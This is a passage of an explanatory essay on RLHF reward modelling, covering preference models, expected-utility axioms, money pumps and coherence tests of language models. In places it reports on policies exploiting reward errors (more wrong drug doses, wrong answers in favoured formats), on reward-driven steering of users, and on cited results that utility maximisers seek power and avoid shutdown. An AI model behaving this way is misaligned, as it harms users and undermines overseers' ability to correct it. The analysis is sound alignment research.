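The summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret model applies the logistic curve to the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, and predicts that 98% of people prefer the first segment. Most people presumably would prefer it.

Knox and colleagues also compare how much could be learned about the reward under each model with unlimited data. Raising the reward for every step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so the summed-reward model predicts the same choices. But the best policy changes from heading for the goal to never finishing. Regret distinguishes the two rewards because reaching the goal is optimal only under the first. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences generated by regret always identify a reward with the same set of best policies as the true one, and that summed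 reward lacks this guarantee when episodes can differ in length, when choices contain no noise, or when each segment has only one step.

They then collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple simulated environment whose true reward they had set. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and policies trained with it scored higher on the true reward. Knowing the true reward makes this comparison cleaner than any test with language models, where people have to judge how good a policy is.

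All three grounds favoured regret, so the example doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. The identifiability result holds only if people choose by regret. To do so, they must recognise good decisions and prefer them to lucky ones, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

The choice between the two models makes no difference for complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that the models coincide when two segments start in the same state, run to the end, and take place in an environment that reacts without randomness. A written answer meets these conditions, since each word is just added to the text. The choice matters for partial responses and for agents that act in a changing environment.

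### What response times add

Response times can separate some explanations that votes cannot. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing reanalysed, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. This is little information per judgment, but annotation platforms often record response times already, so collecting it takes almost no extra effort.

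Xing suggests that response times could tell a close pair from one with a large difference that annotators failed to notice. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a larger difference between the bars was also easier to see. In a standard psychological model of such decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence at a rate $v$ until it reaches a threshold $a$. With the noise scaled to 1, the log-odds of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

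$$\ell=2va,\qquad T=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

An annotator with $v=0.4$ and $a=0.5$ chooses the better option 60% of the time, as does one with $v=0.2$ and $a=1$, who takes four times as long. A developer can therefore use response times to tell whether a 60% split came from hasty judgment of a clear difference or careful judgment of a slight one. But $v$ depends on both the size of the difference and how visible it is. A serious error that is hard to notice in a fluent answer gives a low $v$, just as a trivial difference does, and annotators would take equally long over both. To find such errors, a developer has to give annotators expert help or better tools and see whether their votes change.

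### A selection procedure

A developer can first use accuracy to discard poor reward models, without treating small differences among the rest as meaningful. If the reward model will be used to pick among sampled responses, a trial with 16 responses per prompt is a good guide to how well it will do. If it will be used to train a policy, it should start from the same model family as that policy, and its rewards should vary across the policy's own responses.

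A gain in likelihood may be due to chance. Suppose a general preference model predicts the true win rates and the scalar model's loss is higher by $g$ nats per comparison. If the scalar model's errors are small, about $8/g$ held-out votes are needed for the gain to exceed two standard errors. The misfit in the Chatbot Arena votes, about 0.0009 nats after allowing for noise, would take about 9,000 votes to detect this way. The misfit in the 60% table would take about 3,600, and that in the two-thirds cycle about 140.

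Even a real improvement in fit doesn't justify dropping a consistency requirement if the improvement comes from something unrelated to response quality. Suppose annotators favour whichever response comes first by 0.2 in log-odds. A pairwise model that learns this habit gains about 0.005 nats per vote over an antisymmetric model, more than five times the Arena misfit. The gain will also appear on held-out votes, because those annotators have the same habit, but it doesn't help the developer find better responses. The developer should also keep the scalar reward if cycles are no more common in the real votes than in votes simulated from that reward, or if they disappear when the same people judge again.

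Asking an annotator to repeat their judgments is the most direct way to check whether their cycles reflect cyclic preferences or errors. Suppose an annotator has a consistent ranking but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their answers on three responses form a cycle, the same cycle has only an 11% chance of recurring in a second round. This chance is at most 12.5% for any error rate that is the same on all three pairs. If the annotator's preferences really are cyclic and the error rate is still 20%, the chance is about 50%. Retesting 40 cycles would produce about 4 repeats if the preferences are consistent and about 20 if they are cyclic.

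Fit should take priority over the consistency constraint when preference cycles persist through such checks and the scalar model fits clearly worse because it ignores them. The best replacement for the scalar model depends on where the cycles persist.

| What the developer measures | Result | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs among three responses, judged by people from different groups | Cycles in the pooled votes but not within each group | A separate scalar reward for each group, with an explicit rule for combining them |
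| The same pairs with more time or expert help | Majorities grow and the cycle sum shrinks | A scalar reward fitted to the more careful votes |
| The same pairs in both orders, judged twice by the same people | The same cycles recur | A general preference model |
| Response times on evenly split pairs | Many quick judgments | No new model until annotators have judged those pairs again more slowly |

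These measurements should start with pairs where the scalar reward contradicts a clear majority, because the choice of model changes which response the policy learns to prefer in those pairs. In Xing's example, that pair is A and B. More careful judgments of all three pairs would increase A's majorities over B and C, and a scalar reward fit to the new votes would rank A first.

If two reward models remain, the developer can train a policy on each and have people compare the policies' outputs. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% at two standard errors takes 400 independent comparisons, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes 2,500. The judges need more time or expertise than the original annotators, because people with the same habits would again favour a polished wrong answer.

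## Using the learned score as a utility to maximise

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still lead the policy to bad decisions. Training maximises expected reward, an average over the responses the policy might write, so the result depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards as well as their order. Decision theorists call a score that supports such averaging a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Preferences must meet stricter conditions to be represented by such a utility than by a ranking.

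Suppose a user asks for the date of an obscure treaty. The policy can state a date, which will be right half the time, or it can express uncertainty and point to a good source. A right date is the best of the three responses and a wrong date is the worst.

| | Wrong date | "Unsure", with a source | Right date | Average for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Guess |
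| Square root of the reward | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.87 | Say "unsure" |

Taking the square roots of the rewards keeps their ranking but reverses the decision. With the original rewards, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the date has more than a one in three chance of being right. With the square roots, that chance must be above 58%.

### The expected-utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when averaging is legitimate. Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A policy is a lottery over responses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Here $A\succsim B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$, and $pA+(1-p)C$ means getting $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

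| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$, or both |
| Transitivity | If $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$ |
| Independence | $A\succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If $A\succsim B\succsim C$, some $p$ makes $pA+(1-p)C$ exactly as good as $B$ |

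Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a utility so that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The only ways to change these utilities without changing the preferences are to multiply them all by a positive number, add a constant to them all, or do both. Taking square roots does neither, so the two rows of the table represent different preferences about risk.

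Continuity also suggests how to measure a utility. We can give the wrong date a utility of 0 and the right date a utility of 1, then ask the user what chance of a right date would make a guess exactly as good as the "unsure" answer. That chance is the utility of "unsure". A user who says one in three has the preferences in the first row, and a user who says 58% has those in the second. Bowling and colleagues show that gambles can be used to compare any two differences in utility. If a coin toss between $A$ and $D$ is exactly as good as a coin toss between $B$ and $C$, then $A$ is better than $B$ by as much as $C$ is better than $D$.

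### What the Bradley-Terry scale measures

Annotators normally compare two finished responses rather than two gambles, and the Bradley-Terry fit infers the size of the reward gap from how often they prefer one response to the other. Rewards of 0 for the wrong date, 1 for "unsure" and 3 for the right date mean that annotators prefer "unsure" to the wrong date 73% of the time, and the right date to "unsure" 88% of the time. If the second figure were 68%, the fitted rewards would be close to 0, 1 and 1.73, the square roots of the original rewards.

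The right date might win 88% of the time because users value it highly, or because annotators can check it in seconds. A benefit that wins 68% of the time might be large but hard to verify. Neither figure measures how much risk of a wrong date people would accept.

A language model picks its next token $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where $u_i$ is an internal score and $\tau$ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster show that this is equivalent to adding random noise of scale $\tau$ to every score and picking the token with the highest total. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so its choices reveal only the order of the scores. Choices by annotators who never disagreed or made mistakes would also reveal only an order. The sizes of the gaps between scores in a Bradley-Terry fit therefore come entirely from people's errors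 and disagreements.

The two scales agree if the log-odds for every pair are the same multiple of the difference in utility. Uneven attention breaks this condition, as in Xing's example. The condition would also fail for a subject on which everyone can see the difference between two answers but nobody cares much about it.

Experiments on risk avoid the problem by varying the stakes and the odds. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offer language models a sure sum $S$ or a chance $p$ of winning $G$, and model the probability of gambling as

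$$P(\text{gamble})=\sigma\big(k\,[\,w(p)\,G^{\rho}-S^{\rho}\,]+b\big)$$

where $k$ measures how reliably choices follow the difference in value, $\rho$ the attitude to risk, $w(p)$ the weight given to the chance of winning, and $b$ a general lean towards or away from gambling. If the weight equals the stated chance, a 10% chance of \$100 is worth more than a sure \$5 when $\rho=1$ (10 against 5) but less when $\rho=0.5$ (1 against 2.24). Reliability and risk attitude are separate parameters here, while votes on finished responses provide no way to tell them apart.

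Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. He notes that preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. Having many dimensions does not in itself violate the conditions, because a person can weigh accuracy against tone and arrive at one utility. Ordinary comparison data also cannot show whether independence or continuity holds, since both axioms are about gambles that annotators were never offered.

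Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by arguing that people may have coherent goals even when they choose badly in pursuing them. This is a good defence for a designer who writes down a reward directly. It is less helpful when a reward model is learned from human feedback, because people's choices are then the only evidence of their goals.

### When order is enough

A developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the order of the rewards. The order would also be enough to determine the behaviour of a policy that could give any response to any prompt and was not penalised for changing, because it would always give the top response.

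With the usual penalty, the distances between rewards affect the best policy. Suppose the starting model gives three responses equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the best policy gives the top response 84% of the time, the middle one 11% and the worst 4%. With the square roots of those rewards, the shares are 60%, 29% and 11%. At this value of $\beta$, the original rewards make the policy's odds between any two responses match the odds in the votes, so the Bradley-Terry scale is the right one if the developer wants the policy to mirror the votes. If the developer instead wants the policy to maximise something, the votes do not determine which scale to use.

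Distances between rewards also matter because a single network has to answer every prompt, and training may improve one answer while making another worse. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a correctly spelled joke to a misspelled one, a reward gap of 2.94. Only 60% prefer a correct drug dose to a subtly wrong one, because few of them notice the error, so that gap is 0.41. If both prompts are equally common, a change that makes correct spelling 10 percentage points more likely and the correct dose 50 points less likely raises the average reward, because the gain of $0.1\times2.94=0.29$ exceeds the loss of $0.5\times0.41=0.20$. The policy therefore learns to spell better and give more wrong doses, even though the reward model ranks both pairs correctly.

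Finally, the policy often can't control which outcome it gets. That was the difficulty in the treaty example, and it is common for agents that run code or deal with people.

### Rewards summed over a task

An agent that works in many steps may receive a reward at each step, and training then maximises the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed this way. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis assumes.

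The four axioms alone give a utility for each complete history of observations and actions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the theorem in this form, as a function that scores whole trajectories. Breaking that utility into a reward for each step requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It allows one to write

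$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is history $h$ with one extra step $t$ at the beginning, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The extra step may shrink the difference in utility between two later histories, but it cannot reverse it. If there is no discount and two histories are equally likely, it must not matter which of them gets the extra step.

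A preference for consistent spelling violates this axiom. Suppose a document has two paragraphs, and a reader is happy with British or American spelling as long as both paragraphs match. Which spelling is better in the second paragraph then depends on the spelling in the first. But in the formula, the first paragraph only multiplies the difference between the two options by a non-negative number, so it cannot reverse which spelling scores higher. A reward that scores each paragraph separately therefore cannot express this preference.

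The solution is to let the reward depend on what came before, since, as Bowling and colleagues point out, one can always define the reward for a step as the change in the utility of the whole history. A reward model that scores a finished answer as a whole already takes the earlier steps into account, so the fifth axiom doesn't restrict it. The problem arises when developers score the steps of a long task separately. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reached a similar result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, showing that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the original four.

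Summed rewards also need a meaningful zero. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the rewards for steps are unique up to a positive multiple, but Bradley-Terry rewards can be shifted by an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If training adds up rewards over a conversation, a high constant for recipe requests rewards the policy for steering users towards recipes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a general incentive for systems that sum rewards across contexts to enter and stay in those with higher rewards, for example by persuading a user to give easier instructions.

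Some sensible goals don't fit any single reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least 0. Option A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, option B scores 3 and −1, and option C scores 0 and 1. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But an even mixture of A and C scores 0.5 for helpfulness, while an even mixture of B and C scores 1.5. Both mixtures meet the safety limit, so the one with B is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with such limits can violate continuity too. A developer who wants a limit on average harm therefore has to impose it separately, because a reward can only penalise harm.

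### Money pumps

The best-known argument for coherent preferences is that a trader can exploit an agent whose preferences are incoherent. Suppose an agent has A, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It then has A again but has paid three fees. This is called a money pump, and the tea-and-coffee consumer was exploited by one.

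The money-pump argument applies to the policy's choices, since a scalar reward model has no preference cycles to exploit. A chatbot that only answers questions may never meet a trader who would exploit such cycles, but an agent that buys and sells for someone could. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues in which language models' intransitive preferences left them open to money pumps. Buchanan and Foster add that the loss would fall on the person who delegated the decision.

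Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's attempt to extend the argument to completeness, and from there to the other axioms. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and A− is slightly worse than A. The agent also has no preference between B and A−, because A and B are such different kinds of good that making A slightly worse doesn't make the agent prefer B. It could then swap A for B, and B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with.

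The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it refuses A− once it has given up A. Petersen has formalised this rule and shown that it protects agents with incomplete preferences.

The same rule would also stop the trader in the cyclic case, but only by making the trader act against a preference. After giving up A for C, the trader would have to refuse B, although it prefers B to C. The agent with incomplete preferences never has to do this, because it has no preference between B and A−. Money pumps are therefore a stronger argument for avoiding cycles than for requiring a complete ranking.

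Acting coherently can also take a lot of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical computation can make choices that both maximise the utility and satisfy the axioms. An agent with limited time may do better with a good approximation, even if its choices are occasionally inconsistent.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that if a system's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choice in another, nobody can rely on it outside the situations they have tested. This reason for wanting coherence is more directly relevant to alignment than the argument about traders, since developers can test only a small fraction of the situations a system will meet.

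### Coherent but wrong

Predictability is valuable when the system pursues an acceptable goal, but Andrews warns that the axioms do not rule out terrible ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a utility function can describe almost any behaviour, including doing nothing.

Coherence could make a bad objective more dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results that, for a wide range of utility functions, an agent that maximises expected utility will seek power over its environment and avoid being shut down. A less coherent system might pursue a bad objective less effectively. Whether coherence helps therefore depends on how good the objective is, which a consistency test cannot measure.

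Another objection is that human values may not form a single utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, and it might not. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function cannot represent incomparable options, so accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals that involve them.

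Such a gap could be visible in the votes. Suppose annotators who can't compare A with B choose at random, so that each wins half the time. An improved version, A+, beats A 73% of the time but still only ties with B. The log-odds are 1 for A+ over A and 0 for the other two pairs, so the cycle sum is 1. A scalar reward that matched the tie between A and B and the 73% win rate of A+ over A would predict that A+ also beats B 73% of the time. A developer could look for this pattern by recording the pairs that annotators say they cannot compare. Christiano and colleagues left such pairs out of their data.

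Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building systems that are coherent only locally. Such a system would have complete preferences within a task, and could maximise a utility there, but it would have no preferences between tasks and so no reason to steer its user from one to another. Ordinary reward models already have something like this property, because Bradley-Terry rewards are meaningful only among responses to the same prompt. Summing rewards over several prompts that the policy can influence removes it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that globally coherent systems are impossible to align, and they say it is still unclear how to build in incomplete preferences at scale.

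### Coherence tests of language models

Experiments on whether trained systems have coherent preferences have produced conflicting results. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of statements about possible outcomes. According to Ajayi and colleagues, the study found that a utility function fitted the choices, the preferences were stable and transitive, and coherence increased with scale.

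Ajayi and colleagues put the same idea to a stricter test. They took statements from that study and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They checked the ladders with another language model and kept 100. Each model under test then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so when the first gets better, so the more desirable versions on a ladder should never have lower win rates than the less desirable ones.

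On average over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves met this standard, even though the models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97% of the time. Model size did not reliably predict coherence. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the mid-sized one did better than both the smallest and the largest.

| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
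|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more coherent. The results for five of the six models support this, but those for GLM-4.5 do not. However, a flat curve never falls, so a model that always chooses the fixed statement, however good the alternative becomes, gets a perfect coherence score. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, all six models had fewer curves with a significant trend, so part of the apparent gain may come from flatter curves. Scoring only the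 curves that change would show whether it does.

The measure is also harsh in the other direction, because it counts a fall from 10 wins to 9 in 20 trials as a failure. Most curves rose overall, and the best non-decreasing curve explained 93% of the variation on average. The models' choices are less orderly than a fitted utility suggests, but that doesn't show that the models lack preferences. Incomparable values probably don't explain the failures, because the models usually chose one side almost every time instead of splitting evenly. Coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from, much as a pool of annotators with different tastes produces inconsistent votes.

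Tak and colleagues tested the four expected-utility axioms directly and also found that models comply with them more often when they reason first. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded that sum. It still strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. When a prompt told it to act out fear, it almost never gambled, although its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't mean that a model has one stable attitude to risk.

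Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse when they chose between investments by answering with a single token, without reasoning first. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, but adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. Because a model can pass one test of coherence and fail another, a claim about the coherence of trained systems needs to specify the test.

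### From the reward model to the policy

These experiments examined finished systems and did not vary the reward model, so they cannot show whether a more consistent reward produces a more consistent policy. In one suggestive comparison from Ajayi and colleagues, 10.1% of the curves never fell for the GLM-4.5 base model, which was trained only to predict text, against 79.5% for the hybrid model without reasoning. The hybrid model had further training, but such training can involve much more than a reward model. The base model's score also came from its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

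Consistency may not carry over from the reward model to the policy. A scalar reward model is consistent about the responses to a single prompt, but a test of the policy's preferences uses several prompts. Suppose the prompts are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", and the reward model gives 1 to the answers "A", "B" and "C" respectively and 0 to the alternatives. Each prompt has only two responses, so every cycle sum is zero. The policy that maximises this reward nevertheless prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To prevent this, a constraint would have to link the rewards for different prompts, or apply to the policy's own choices, as Andrews's penalties do.

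Consistency does not stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward either. Xing's fixed bonus for familiar formats passes the cycle-sum test, yet a policy could raise its score by putting wrong answers in those formats.

Experiments that change the reward model and then measure the policy have not tested whether making the reward model more consistent makes the policy safer, makes its choices more coherent, or reduces its exploitation of the reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead changed the shape of the reward, Zhou and colleagues limited the gaps between rewards, and Huang and colleagues compared scalar with general preference models on chat benchmarks.

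An experiment could test this directly. A developer would train policies from the same starting model and the same votes, some with a scalar reward and others with a general preference model under cycle penalties of different strengths. Each version would need several runs to distinguish the effects of the penalty from chance. The developer would measure how often each policy's choices form cycles and how well it does on safety tests. Independent human ratings, collected throughout training, would show whether the responses were still improving as the reward rose.
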